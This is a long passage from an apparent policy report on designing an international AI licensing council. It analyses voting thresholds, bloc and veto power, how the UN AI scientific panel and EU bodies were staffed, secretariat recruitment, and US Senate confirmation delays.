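Under a two-thirds rule, whether more seats make agreement harder depends on how likely each member is to approve. If each of 60 members approves with probability 0.9, a proposal is practically certain to get the 40 votes it needs. If the probability is 0.5, the chance of success is below 1 percent, compared with 15 percent in the smaller council. This is because the share of members who approve is more likely to be close to the individual probability in a larger council, and 0.9 is well above two-thirds while 0.5 is below it.

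The council can also require ten votes both to permit a project and to forbid it. If each of the 15 members is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, neither side reaches ten about 70 percent of the time. The default then decides most cases, so whoever drafted the clause that sets it has more influence than any member.

Ties are a smaller problem. If ten members each approve independently with probability 0.5, they split five to five about 25 percent of the time. A council of 15 can't tie if every member votes, but if one stays away, the chance of a tie is 21 percent under the same assumption. Giving the chair a casting vote solves this, though members may then fight over who becomes chair.

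### When members vote in blocs

Real governments don't decide independently, because they have allies, trade favours and read the same intelligence reports. Suppose the 15 members form one bloc of eight and one of seven, and each bloc always votes together.

If each bloc approves with probability 0.5, independently of the other, a proposal gets all 15 votes 25 percent of the time. This is thousands of times more often than with 15 separate voters, because only two decisions have to agree. A proposal also passes 25 percent of the time under the ten-vote rule, since neither bloc has ten votes alone. Under simple majority, it still passes 50 percent of the time, because the bloc of eight decides every vote.

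Now suppose that the blocs are opposed, so that each rejects whatever the other wants. The council never passes anything under unanimity or the ten-vote rule. It always reaches a decision under simple majority, but the same seven members always lose. Maggi and Morelli's argument applies most strongly here, especially if the laboratories are in the seven losing countries.

If each bloc has seven members and one government belongs to neither, that government decides every simple-majority vote on which the blocs oppose each other, however small the country is. But its vote can't break a deadlock under the ten-vote rule, because it gives either side only eight votes.

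### How much power a share of votes gives

When members have unequal votes, a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. The *Banzhaf index* measures how often a member's vote changes the result. The calculation starts with every group of members that has enough votes to win. Each member's count is the number of these groups that would lose without it, and its index is that count divided by the total for all members.

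If four members hold 52, 16, 16 and 16 percent of the votes and decisions require a simple majority, the largest member can pass or block any proposal alone. The other members' votes never change the outcome, so the largest has 100 percent of the power.

If a decision needs 67 percent of the vote, the largest member, with 52 percent, needs at least one of the three small members, which have 16 percent each. The small members have only 48 percent together, so they can't win without the largest. The largest can win with any one of the others (three ways), any two (three ways) or all three (one way), which makes seven winning groups. It is essential in all seven, while each small member is essential only when it is the sole partner. Members are therefore essential ten times in total, so the index is 70 percent for the largest and 10 percent for each of the others.

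Higher thresholds continue the shift, although the shares of votes stay the same:

| Votes needed | Power of the member with 52% | Power of each member with 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 100% | 0% |
| 67% | 70% | 10% |
| 75% | 40% | 20% |
| 85% | 25% | 25% |

If decisions require 85 percent of the votes, all four members must agree, and the member with more than half the votes has no more power than any other. A government may therefore gain more by bargaining over the threshold than over its share of the votes.

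The index treats every combination of members as equally likely, which is a serious weakness when some of them are close allies. If the three small members in the example always vote together, they become one member with 48 percent of the votes. At a threshold of 67 percent, neither side can win without the other, so the bloc has half the power, up from the combined 30 percent its members had when they voted separately. This supports MacAskill's advice that the chip-producing allies should form a coalition before they bargain with Washington.

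The index also combines the power to pass a measure with the power to block one. At an 85 percent threshold, each of the four members can block anything and none can achieve much. This kind of equality might suit a body meant to prevent dangerous research, but it would work much less well for one that has to update safety rules every few months.

### Vetoes and chambers

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term *veto player* for a person or group whose consent is needed to change policy. More veto players generally make change harder, especially if they want very different things.

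Suppose a council sets a limit on the size of training runs by consensus. One government prefers a limit of 10²³ FLOP and another prefers 10²⁵. If the current limit is between those numbers, it stays where it is, because any change would make one of them worse off. Adding a third government that prefers 10²⁴ makes no difference, because it will accept any change that the first two accept. Adding a fourth that prefers 10²⁷ matters much more, because it can block a reduction from 10²⁶ that the others would accept. The number of members therefore matters less than how far apart the most cautious and least cautious members are.

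A veto can also belong to a group. Members of the International Seabed Authority have equal votes, but groups of them hold vetoes. In 1982, several industrialised countries, including the United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany, rejected the seabed rules in the newly completed UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (Bräuninger and König, 2000, *Making Rules for Governing Global Commons*). The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) changed the voting rules, and Wolfrum (1995) considers this change to have been necessary for wider acceptance of the regime.

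The Authority's council has 36 members. Four are large consumers or importers of the relevant minerals, four are major exporters of them, and four are among the biggest investors in seabed mining. Six more are developing countries with special interests, such as islands and landlocked states, and the other 18 are chosen so that each region has a fair share of the seats. The agreement keeps one of the consumer seats open for the United States by offering it to the country that had the world's largest economy when the convention took effect in 1994.

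The consumers, the investors and the exporters each form a *chamber*, and the developing countries in the remaining seats form a fourth. Members look for consensus first. If they can't find it, a substantive decision needs two thirds of the votes and fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. Three of the four investor countries can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members want.

Mining licences follow a different rule, which favours the applicant by default. An expert commission examines each plan and decides by simple majority whether to recommend it. The council can refuse a recommended plan only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber, so two of the four investor countries could save the plan against the votes of the other 34 members. If the council reaches no decision within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved. Without a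 recommendation, the applicant needs an ordinary two-thirds vote. If an AI treaty had the same clause, a training run recommended by the technical body could begin if governments failed to reach a decision within two months.

In *When Simple Voting Doesn't Work*, Bräuninger tested whether chambers lead to better decisions. He used the positions of 150 states in the 1970s negotiations on how much mining to allow, what fees to charge and who should get the revenue, each on a scale from 1 to 10. He then calculated which policies would be stable in the councils of 1996 to 2002, meaning that no coalition with enough votes to replace them would want to.

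With one vote per country and 25 votes needed, the stable policies for 1996 were close to what developing countries wanted and about 5.5 points from the consumer countries' positions. The Authority's actual rule reduced that distance to 3.7 points. A stricter version, which requires a majority in every chamber, reduced it to zero. But it also made the range of policies that nobody could overturn about a hundred times as large as under the actual rule, so protecting each group more strongly increased the risk that nothing would change.

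Bräuninger concludes that the Authority's rule works better than simple equal voting but cannot guarantee effective decisions. Weighted voting that gave each chamber the same total number of votes produced similar results. His data on states' positions were twenty years old when the council first met. He also treats all 24 remaining members as one chamber, whereas the treaty includes only the developing countries among them in that chamber. The direction of the result is therefore probably more reliable than the exact distances.

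The Authority has adopted rules for exploration, but those for commercial mining are still unfinished, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). By July, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause, while others complained about the delay. In 2025 a mining company announced that it would apply for permission under American law instead. The chambers can't be blamed for the delay, since the Authority's members still work mainly by consensus. The members disagree about whether mining should happen at all, as those of an AI council might disagree about superintelligence.

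### Do equal seats cause deadlock?

A council deadlocks when its members disagree and neither side can reach the voting threshold. If a council with equal votes is split eight to seven, it can reach a decision by simple majority but not under a two-thirds rule. Weighted voting that gives the larger bloc 60 percent of the votes still leaves it short of two-thirds. Weighting ends the deadlock only when it lifts one side over the threshold, and the other side then loses every vote on which the blocs disagree. If the blocs agree, the proposal passes under any of these rules.

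When votes are unequal, a council's ability to act seems to depend on whether its most powerful members agree. The UN Security Council was often unable to act during the Cold War because the United States and the Soviet Union both had vetoes and disagreed. The IMF stayed active, Blake and Payton argue, because the rich countries that held most of its votes agreed on its broad aims. There is also some evidence against consensus rules from a survey, cited by Forethought, in which people who work at international organisations saw less problem-solving where members decide by consensus.

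The best evidence for blaming deadlock on equal seats comes from the legal scholar Stephen Zamora, whom Forethought also cites. He observed in 1980 that the most efficient economic organisations had weighted votes. But those organisations also had well-defined tasks, objective criteria for their decisions and highly competent staff, which he thought helped to explain how often their members agreed. A licensing council for AI might have none of these in its first years.

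Equal seats do make deadlock more likely when every seat carries a veto, because each new member is one more that can block.

Voting rules can also lead to deadlock indirectly, if a country that expects to lose votes demands a veto as a condition of joining. When bauxite producers set up an association to coordinate their exports, Australia was the only developed country among the founders and feared that the others would outvote it. Blake and Payton report that the other founders accepted unanimity to secure its membership. The United States and China would be in a similar position on an AI council with equal seats, and they would be harder to do without than Australia was. If the other governments secured their participation by agreeing to a consensus rule, every other member would also get a veto.

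## How council members and staff are chosen

Council members may be diplomats who vote as instructed or scientists whom no government can overrule, depending mainly on who appoints them and who can dismiss them. A council also has to hire a secretariat, which may be harder for AI than for most subjects because few people can examine a frontier model and companies pay them very well.

### Four routes to a seat

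| Route | Who can remove the member | Whose instructions bind | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diplomat sent by a government | The government, at any time | The government's | UN Security Council |
| An expert named by a government | The government, by naming someone else | Often nobody's on paper | Advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report |
| An expert elected from national lists | Only the other judges, unanimously, in this example | Nobody's | International Court of Justice |
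| An expert chosen by an international official | Unclear in this example, which has no rule on dismissal | Nobody's | UN scientific panel on AI |

A diplomat's vote commits their government. If an ambassador votes to forbid a training run, the ministries that would have to enforce the decision have probably already agreed to it. But few diplomats can judge a technical file, so they depend on advice from their government, which can delay the vote if it is undecided. A new government can also recall the ambassador and reverse the country's position.

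An expert named by a government will usually understand the subject better. The expert may be free to speak independently, but the government can name someone else if it dislikes what they say. This matters less to a tenured professor, who risks only the council seat, than to a civil servant, who may risk a career.

Electing members weakens their home governments' hold on them. Judges of the International Court of Justice serve for nine years, so they can risk displeasing the country they come from. Candidates still have to get onto the ballot and win support from many governments. Those governments often trade votes across unrelated elections, so an excellent candidate from a country with little to trade can lose to a mediocre one.

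An international official who picks experts from an open call can focus on merit and balance. The experts do not owe their seats to any government, but governments have not promised to follow their decisions. This does little harm on a body that writes reports. On a licensing council, however, 15 independent scientists could vote to stop a training run and have nobody willing to enforce the decision.

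A licensing council therefore probably needs members who vote as their governments instruct and independent experts who examine the evidence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommended a similar division for the UN's scientific panel, with an advisory council of 40 member states alongside an expert committee. The governments that created the panel chose a single body of experts instead.

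### How the UN filled its scientific panel

The creation of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is useful evidence of how governments might fill seats on a stronger body, because all UN member states had a say in the panel's rules.

Those rules went through six versions between March and August 2025. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, summarises the earliest in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. Under that version, the Secretary-General would have appointed 20 experts to run the work, and the General Assembly would have elected 40 more people to an advisory committee. Under the May version, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a committee of 20 would have appointed the panel. A new plenary of member states would have elected half of that committee from governments'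 nominees, and the Secretary-General would have chosen the other half. The plenary would also have met twice a year to discuss the panel's work.

CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that by June the negotiators had dropped both the committee and the plenary. From then on, the Secretary-General was to recommend 40 people after an open call, and the Assembly was to appoint them. Governments kept arguing about how much their own nominations should count. The second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), asked the Secretary-General to give these nominations "due consideration". The third revision added a limit of two members per nationality. The fourth, of 17 July, removed both provisions and instead set a limit of two members with the same affiliation, such as an employer.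 The final resolution includes the request to consider governments' nominations and both limits.

Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, describes the dispute behind these changes. Developing countries wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the panel's administration and a larger one in nominating experts. The Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Oweke negotiated for the bloc of 134 developing countries, so this is one side's account, but the changes in the drafts are consistent with it.

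A country with few well-known researchers could reasonably expect a contest on merit alone to favour people at rich universities and companies. But a scientist who needs a minister's nomination has a reason to avoid findings the minister would dislike. Governments have not settled this argument on climate change either. In a 2026 review of how the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, selects its authors, Russia wanted unconditional priority for government-nominated experts. Panama wanted to put developing countries' participation first, while Switzerland and Sweden wanted only targeted changes.

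The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted on 26 August, created a panel of 40 people who serve for three years in their personal capacity. UN employees cannot be members. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep disclosing them while they serve. The resolution has no clause on dismissal, so it is unclear what would happen to a member who hid a conflict or stopped coming to meetings. Governments can, however, reconsider the whole panel's mandate at a review in 2027, more than a year before the members' terms end.

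The United Nations accepted applications for the unpaid seats from 25 September to 31 October 2025, according to its *Open Call for Candidates*. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel. About 1.5 percent of them got a seat. The UN announced that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates before the Secretary-General made his recommendation.

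The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists 40 members of 37 nationalities. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and every other country represented, including India and Saint Kitts and Nevis, has one. In *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, Desmarais counts 12 European members, including those from Russia and Türkiye, but she leaves out the British member, who brings the total to 13. Eight members come from Africa.

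Nationality is a poor guide to where the members work. At least ten have posts at American companies or universities, although only two are American. The members who work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce come from Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy. Of the eight African members, four have posts at universities in Europe or North America, and a fifth works for Microsoft in Kenya. The limit on nationality therefore did little to spread influence among employers. The limit on affiliation did more, since Princeton and ETH Zurich have both reached it. But it applies to each company separately, so it would allow two people from each of 20 American companies, if no more than two people shared a nationality.

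On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly appointed everyone on the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay and the United States, which had asked for the recorded vote, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence." She also objected to "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen its members, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. Her second objection has some merit. The criteria were public, but outsiders would find it hard to check how three UN bodies and the Secretary-General narrowed 2,600 candidates to 40.

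Ukraine objected to one person, Andrei Neznamov of Russia, a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not reject him without rejecting the other 39. A single vote is quick and prevents governments from blocking each other's scientists one by one, but it also makes it harder to reject a bad candidate.

Professors from Minnesota and Colorado serve on the panel even though the US government opposes it. If the government had controlled an American seat, it could have left the seat empty.

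The UN made the appointments 170 days after the resolution, and no national parliament had to approve them. The panel first met on 3 March and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

The AI panel's members had a July deadline for a report but no rules of procedure. At the climate panel, Oweke explains, a plenary of all member states sets the rules. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel, so they passed a vague resolution that leaves out how the panel should make its rules. The AI panel's own leaders, two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, have to write the rules and then apply them. In February, Britain had urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish what they agreed.

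Bengio told the General Assembly that by June the panel's members had formed seven working groups and ranked the ones they wanted to join (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Volunteers kept each group on schedule but had no extra say, and an editorial group open to all members made urgent decisions. Ressa said that members serve "as individuals, not as delegations" and that any of them could register dissent from a passage. The EU still wanted to know how the panel handled conflicts of interest and real scientific disagreements. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had neither explained how it reached decisions without consensus nor published its members' interests. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline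 Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that those interests were again in dispute.

Forty scientists who get along can write a report under improvised rules, but a licensing council would need established rules from the start, because the first company to lose a vote would ask which rule the council had followed. The lack of pay is also a problem, because most panel members attended two or three meetings a week, which is easier for people whose employers let them do it during working hours.

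### National seats in the EU and on the Safety Report

The EU separates representation from expertise. Under its AI Act, each of the 27 member states designates one representative to the AI Board, which advises on how to apply the law. Representatives serve three-year terms, which their governments can renew once. They must have relevant competence and powers at home, so most are likely to be officials. The fixed term gives them some security, but they still work for the state that sent them. Governments can be slow to make even simple designations. Many missed the act's August 2025 deadline for naming the national authorities that enforce it.

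The European Commission chooses the experts separately. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, its scientific panel has 60 members, with no more than three nationals of any one country, so they come from at least 20 countries. They can alert the EU's AI Office to systemic risks and advise it on how to classify and test the most capable models. *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, urged the Commission not to "blindly trust" governments' recommendations and to find people in their twenties and thirties who are shaping frontier AI. Such people would know current models best, though many would have ties to the companies under review.

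Countries advise on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, but do not control it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules. Each country that attended the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park nominates one person to an advisory panel, as does the UN. The advisers comment on drafts and try to reach consensus. If they fail, the chair decides, and those who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

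Each government chooses its own adviser. According to the UK government's membership list for the *International AI Safety Report*, by July 2025 Canada had named its chief science adviser and Brazil a university professor, while Australia's entry was "Awaiting nomination". Australia's vacancy could not block the report because the chair had the final say. Governments are unlikely to give a chair that power over their companies' research, so empty seats would be a more serious problem for a licensing council.

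### Recruiting the secretariat

A licensing council can leave much of the science to its staff only if it can find qualified people. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Dividing technical posts equally among the member states would therefore leave some of them vacant or filled by people who could not do the work.

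The UN Charter makes competence and integrity the main consideration in hiring, with "due regard" for recruiting from as many countries as possible. In practice, the UN sets a target range of posts for each country, and governments lobby for the senior ones. If an AI council hired purely on merit, Americans, Chinese and people trained at a few British and American institutions might take most of the technical posts, and the other members would doubt the staff's reports. Limiting each country's share of posts seems better than guaranteeing each a minimum, because a limit never forces the director-general to hire a weak candidate.

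Recruitment could also hurt the countries the council is supposed to include. If a small country has five people who can evaluate a frontier model and the council hires two, the national regulator has only three left to draw on. Fixed terms and a right for staff to return to their old jobs would reduce the damage.

Pay makes it harder to recruit researchers. UN professional salaries are based on those of the best-paid national civil service, in practice the American federal one. Frontier AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much, partly in shares. Some people will accept less for interesting public work, but probably too few for a council to rely on.

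One way around low salaries is *secondment*, in which a government or company lends an employee for a few years and later takes the person back. It is quick, and the lender often pays. But the employee's future depends on the lender, as the case of Vladimir Yakimetz shows. In 1983 Yakimetz, a Soviet citizen on secondment to the UN in New York, applied for asylum in the United States. His superiors rated his work highly, but the UN did not renew his contract, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice let that decision stand.

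Borrowing staff from other international bodies has drawbacks as well. The UN's scientific panel had to rely on existing resources for its secretariat. Oweke writes that governments wanted the secretariat to draw on many agencies rather than be controlled by the UN's digital office, because UN bodies compete for money and mandates. The digital office coordinates it anyway, with some staff from ITU and UNESCO. Tucker and colleagues want the secretariat kept firmly separate from the panel's scientific work, since the office has its own policy goals. A council with its own budget could avoid this problem by hiring its own staff.

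Security clearances give governments another way to influence recruitment. National authorities issue them, usually only to their own citizens or to people they have investigated at length. A government could refuse clearance to keep an independent-minded citizen out of a sensitive post, or refuse to recognise a rival's clearance. No neutral authority could clear Chinese and American engineers to inspect each other's laboratories.

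A host country can also block an appointee by refusing a visa. In 2014 the United States refused one to Hamid Aboutalebi, whom Iran had chosen as its UN ambassador, so he could not take up the post in New York. Similarly, a state can object to individual inspectors whom the IAEA proposes to send there. If an AI treaty allowed unlimited objections, a government could delay an inspection for months without refusing it outright.

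### A staffing plan for 15 seats

The plan below is for a licensing council with 15 member states and one vote each. The numbers are illustrative.

| Post | Number | Who appoints | Term | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 15 | Their governments | 3 years, renewable | The government, if it names a successor at once |
| Alternates | 15 | Their governments, at the same time | 3 years, renewable | The government, on the same condition |
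| Director-general | 1 | The council, by ten votes | 6 years, not renewable | The council, by ten votes, for misconduct or incapacity |
| Technical staff | 60 | The director-general | 5 years, renewable once | The director-general, subject to appeal |
| Trainees | 10 | The director-general | 2 years | The director-general, subject to appeal |

Members should be officials who can commit their governments. Their *alternates*, who vote when they are absent or the seat is vacant, should be technical experts, perhaps from a national AI safety institute. A country with few specialists could name a foreigner or one of its own citizens who works abroad, as many members of the UN panel do.

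Appointing alternates is an easy way to reduce absences. Suppose each member misses one meeting in ten, independently of the others. All 15 countries would then be present at only 21 percent of meetings. If each member has an equally reliable alternate, a country would miss one meeting in a hundred, and all 15 would be present at 86 percent of meetings. Alternates could therefore change results when a decision needs ten votes out of 15, because an absence then has the same effect as a vote against. They don't help if a government has failed to appoint anyone.

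The size of the technical staff depends on the workload. Suppose companies submit 40 applications a year and each one takes four examiners six weeks. That is 960 weeks of work, which would require 24 full-time examiners if each works 40 weeks a year. Another 12 people could inspect data centres, ten could develop tests for new models, eight could protect the secretariat's computers and documents, and six could handle legal questions, for a total of 60 staff. The council would need more if companies changed their plans often or applied for many smaller runs.

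No more than nine of the 60 staff (15 percent) should have the same nationality, so they would come from at least seven countries. A limit of six people from any one previous employer would address the problem that nationality rules missed on the UN panel. The trainee posts would go to people from countries with few specialists, so the council could widen its pool without lowering the standard for examiners.

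The council should pay technical staff on its own pay scale. At an average cost of $400,000 each, including overheads, the 60 staff would cost $24 million a year, or $1.6 million per member state if all paid equally. That is little compared with the cost of a frontier training run, though some governments would object to paying an international official more than a minister. Up to 12 of the staff could be secondees, but the council would pay them and their home employers could not give them instructions. Companies that apply for licences should not be allowed to lend staff.

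The director-general needs enough job security to deliver unwelcome findings. With a single term, there is no reappointment vote that might tempt the director-general to please governments. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows one renewal, which would let members reward a good director-general but would also let either the United States or China veto a second term. The dismissal rule matters just as much. In 2002 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons removed its director-general, José Bustani, at American urging, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but his successor was already in office. Requiring ten votes out of 15 would prevent a dismissal in which almost half the members abstained, and a right to a hearing before the vote would help more than an appeal afterwards.

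The treaty itself needs to set rules for examiners' clearances and visas. Examiners could study the most sensitive material at the company's own site, so that fewer of them would need to handle copies of a model. The company's home state could reject one examiner, but would then have to accept another from the staff list within a week. The council would not begin reviewing the application until an examiner was on site, so a state that stalled would delay its own company.

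The secretariat could not be ready at once. The UN took almost six months to choose 40 part-time experts, and full-time staff would also have to pass security checks and leave their jobs. In the first year, the council would probably have to exceed its limit on secondees and borrow most of its examiners from national AI institutes. Even then, the plan works only if the United States and China let other countries' citizens examine their companies' models. If each rejected the other's nationals, the secretariat could still send examiners from third countries, but it would have far fewer to choose from.

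## Why national legislatures stall appointments

When a government needs its legislature's approval to appoint a council member, it can choose someone in a day and then wait a year to send them. Legislators delay nominees for many reasons, often unrelated to the nominee. They may want a concession from the government on another issue, dislike the body that the nominee would join, or have no time for a vote. The best evidence comes from the United States, where many posts are also empty because the president has not nominated anyone, which a legislature can do little about.

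### When a seat needs confirmation

The US Constitution lets the president appoint ambassadors and other "officers of the United States" only with the Senate's consent. Courts treat a post as an office if it is a continuing position whose holder exercises significant authority under American law. Congress can let the president or a department head appoint lower-ranking officers alone, so whether a lower-ranking post needs Senate consent depends on the statute that creates it.

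The American voting member of a licensing council would probably need Senate confirmation. The Constitution requires it for ambassadors, and Congress has required it by statute for seats at several international bodies. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Readout* (2026), on 1 December 2026 the committee approved Asa Pitt as representative to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons by 12 votes to 9, and Scott Bessent as American governor of the International Monetary Fund and three development banks by 13 to 8. Bessent had been Treasury Secretary since January 2025, so even a minister the Senate has already confirmed may need its approval again for an international seat.

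The two Americans on the UN's scientific panel didn't need Senate confirmation because they have no authority under American law. An alternate on a licensing council might well need it, as the deputy American representative to the UN already does. If Congress treated an AI council the same way, the member and the alternate could both be waiting for the same Senate committee.

The United States must join the council before it can fill a seat. If it joins by treaty, two thirds of the senators present must agree, so 34 can block it when all 100 vote. Presidents have sometimes avoided this requirement, as when the United States joined the IMF under an ordinary act of Congress, which needs a majority in each house. Either way, Congress would probably have to pass a law to make the council's decisions binding on American companies, and that law could also set out how to fill the American seat.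 Senators who dislike the council could therefore obstruct it when the country joins and again whenever the seat falls vacant.

### From vetting to the final vote

Vetting begins before the Senate receives a name. The FBI checks the candidate's background, and ethics officials review their finances. AlZubaidy, Monti and Piper (2025) wrote *Ready, Set...Wait* for the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies how the federal government works. They interviewed more than 20 former nominees. Nominees described spending hundreds of hours on forms, and some paid lawyers and accountants to help. One form, the questionnaire for national security posts, is 136 pages long.

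The president then sends the nomination to the Senate, which refers most nominations to a committee. Nominations for diplomatic posts go to the Foreign Relations Committee. Its staff gather information, much of which the nominee has already given the White House. Senators usually question the nominee at a hearing and afterwards in writing.

*Senate Consideration of Presidential Nominations* (Rybicki, 2023) explains that a committee can report a nomination to the full Senate favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation, or it can take no action. Inaction is more common than outright rejection. A nomination can therefore fail without any senator voting against it.

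If the committee reports the nomination, it goes on the Executive Calendar, the list of nominations and treaties awaiting the full Senate. The quickest way off the list is unanimous consent. On the Senate's last day in session before the November 2026 elections, for example, Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, asked for consent to confirm ten ambassadors. Nobody objected, and the Senate confirmed all ten at once, although the committee had not yet voted on them (Hense, 2026, *10 Career Diplomats Confirmed to Serve as U.S. Ambassadors*).

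A single senator can block confirmation by unanimous consent. A senator places a *hold* on a nominee by signalling that they will object. The nominee can still be confirmed, but the Senate's leaders must then use *cloture*, a formal vote to end debate. That vote takes place two session days after they file for it, and has needed only a simple majority since 2013, or since 2017 for Supreme Court nominees. Up to two more hours of debate follow for most posts, and up to 30 hours for the highest. The Senate then takes a final vote, which also needs a simple majority.

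The US Senate also returns pending nominations to the president when it adjourns at the end of a session or for more than 30 days, unless every senator agrees to keep them. The president then has to submit the name again or find another. Opponents who lack the votes to reject a nominee can sometimes block the appointment by delaying until the session ends.

### How long confirmation takes

AlZubaidy and colleagues compared several presidents:

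| President | Average time to confirmation | Confirmed within three months |
|---|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan, first term | 49 days | More than 90% |
| Donald Trump, first term | 161 days | 34% |
| Joe Biden | 193 days | 25% |

The average wait for Senate confirmation is measured from the day the Senate formally receives a nomination, so it omits earlier vetting and any months the president spent looking for a candidate. It excludes judges, US attorneys and US marshals. It also covers only people the Senate confirmed. Jen Gavito, nominated as ambassador to Libya, withdrew after nearly a year for her family's sake, so her wait does not raise the average.

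The figures differ somewhat. AlZubaidy and colleagues also put Biden's average at "just under five months", or roughly 150 days. An earlier report, the Partnership for Public Service's *Understanding Committee and Floor Delays During The Senate Confirmation Process* (2024), gives an average of 69 days for the Reagan administration and nearly 190 for Biden's. On any of these figures, though, the wait has become roughly three or four times as long.

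Most of that time passes in committee. Biden's nominees spent an average of 121 days there and 70 days waiting for the full Senate. But the wait for the full Senate has grown much faster since George H. W. Bush's presidency, when it averaged about five days. Time in committee has about doubled over the same period.

Most unsuccessful nominations also end at the committee stage. Of 736 Biden nominations in the 2024 report, 78 failed, and 57 of those never left committee. Once a committee had approved a nominee, the chance of confirmation was 97 percent.

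### Group votes since September 2025

In 2025, Senate Democrats demanded recorded votes on nearly all of Trump's nominees. That September, the Republican majority reinterpreted the rules to let the Senate confirm many nominees in one vote without unanimous consent.

The Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025) describes the procedure, which has two rounds. A senator first proposes a resolution that lists the nominees. The Senate can take it up on the next calendar day, vote to end debate two session days after a cloture motion, debate for up to 30 more hours and pass the resolution. The Senate then repeats cloture and up to 30 hours of debate for the nominees themselves, and votes once on the whole list. Each step needs only a simple majority. The procedure excludes most federal judges and 21 senior posts, such as secretary of state. A representative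 to an AI council would probably be eligible.

Brookings' *Will the new Senate rule make it easier for presidents to confirm* (2025) estimates that confirming a list of nominees together takes about 62.5 hours of the full Senate's time, however many names are on it. A single nominee took about three and a half hours under the old procedure, so a list saves time once it has 18 names. The first list had 48 nominees, who would have needed about 168 hours individually, and the second had 108, who would have needed about 378.

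The Senate certainly votes less often now. The Partnership for Public Service's *Fewer nominees, easier confirmations*, an assessment after 400 days of Trump's second term, counts 253 recorded votes on executive nominees before the change and only 36 after it. Yet the average wait was still 157 days, which the Partnership calls the longest on record, against 78 in his first term. (The lower figure presumably covers only the early part of that term, since the average for the whole of it was 161.)

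Group votes did less to shorten the wait because they begin only after a committee has finished. According to Brookings, the nominees whom the Senate had confirmed by mid-September 2025 had spent an average of 56 days in committee and 36 on the calendar. Even if group votes had eliminated the time on the calendar, more than half of the wait would have remained. Committees were also taking 54 percent longer than in Trump's first term. Brookings thinks this was probably because nominees were slow to complete their ethics and background checks, a delay that is hard to blame on the Senate.

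A group vote also cannot fill a post that has no nominee. In the 100 days before the Partnership's assessment, Trump made 25 nominations, less than a third of the historical average. The tax service and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were among the agencies with neither a confirmed head nor a nominee. According to a Politico count quoted in Political Wire's *Time Is Running Out for Trump’s Unconfirmed Nominees* (2026), nearly 100 of about 300 leadership posts in the Cabinet departments were vacant by late November 2026, and only 29 of those had a nominee. Confirming all 29 would still have left about 70 posts empty.

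### The rush of December 2026

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the November elections and take over on 3 January 2027. Trapnell (2026), in *Stephen Miller’s GOP year-end agenda*, reports that the White House wrote to senators on 1 December, urging them to confirm every nominee before the handover. That evening, the Senate, which was aiming to adjourn on 18 December, added to its calendar a resolution for a group vote on 103 nominations. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, had warned in November that Trump "will have a hard time getting any nominees through in the next Congress."

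On 3 December, the Senate voted 51 to 36 to end debate on a resolution of this kind, according to a vote-tracking page, Yeas & Nays' *An executive resolution authorizing the en bloc consideration in Executive Session* (2026). It was probably the same resolution, and the vote did not yet confirm anyone.

Republicans had argued over which names to include, and left out three of Trump's picks for ambassador: Kari Lake for Jamaica, Doug Mastriano for Slovakia and Nate Morris for Colombia. Kaloi (2026), in *GOP Senator Unloads on Three Trump Ambassador Picks*, quotes the Republican senator Thom Tillis as saying that all three had "equivocated" about the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Bernie Moreno, a Colombian-born Republican senator who had worked hard for Morris, blamed "hurt feelings". He said that the Senate could still confirm Morris in a separate vote, but that would take much longer.

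Wesley Hunt, Trump's choice for ambassador to Saudi Arabia, did not even get a committee vote. Tillis and other Republicans had already expressed doubts about him in September, according to *Trump’s Saudi ambassador pick faces early hurdles* (Morganbesser and Mueller, 2026).

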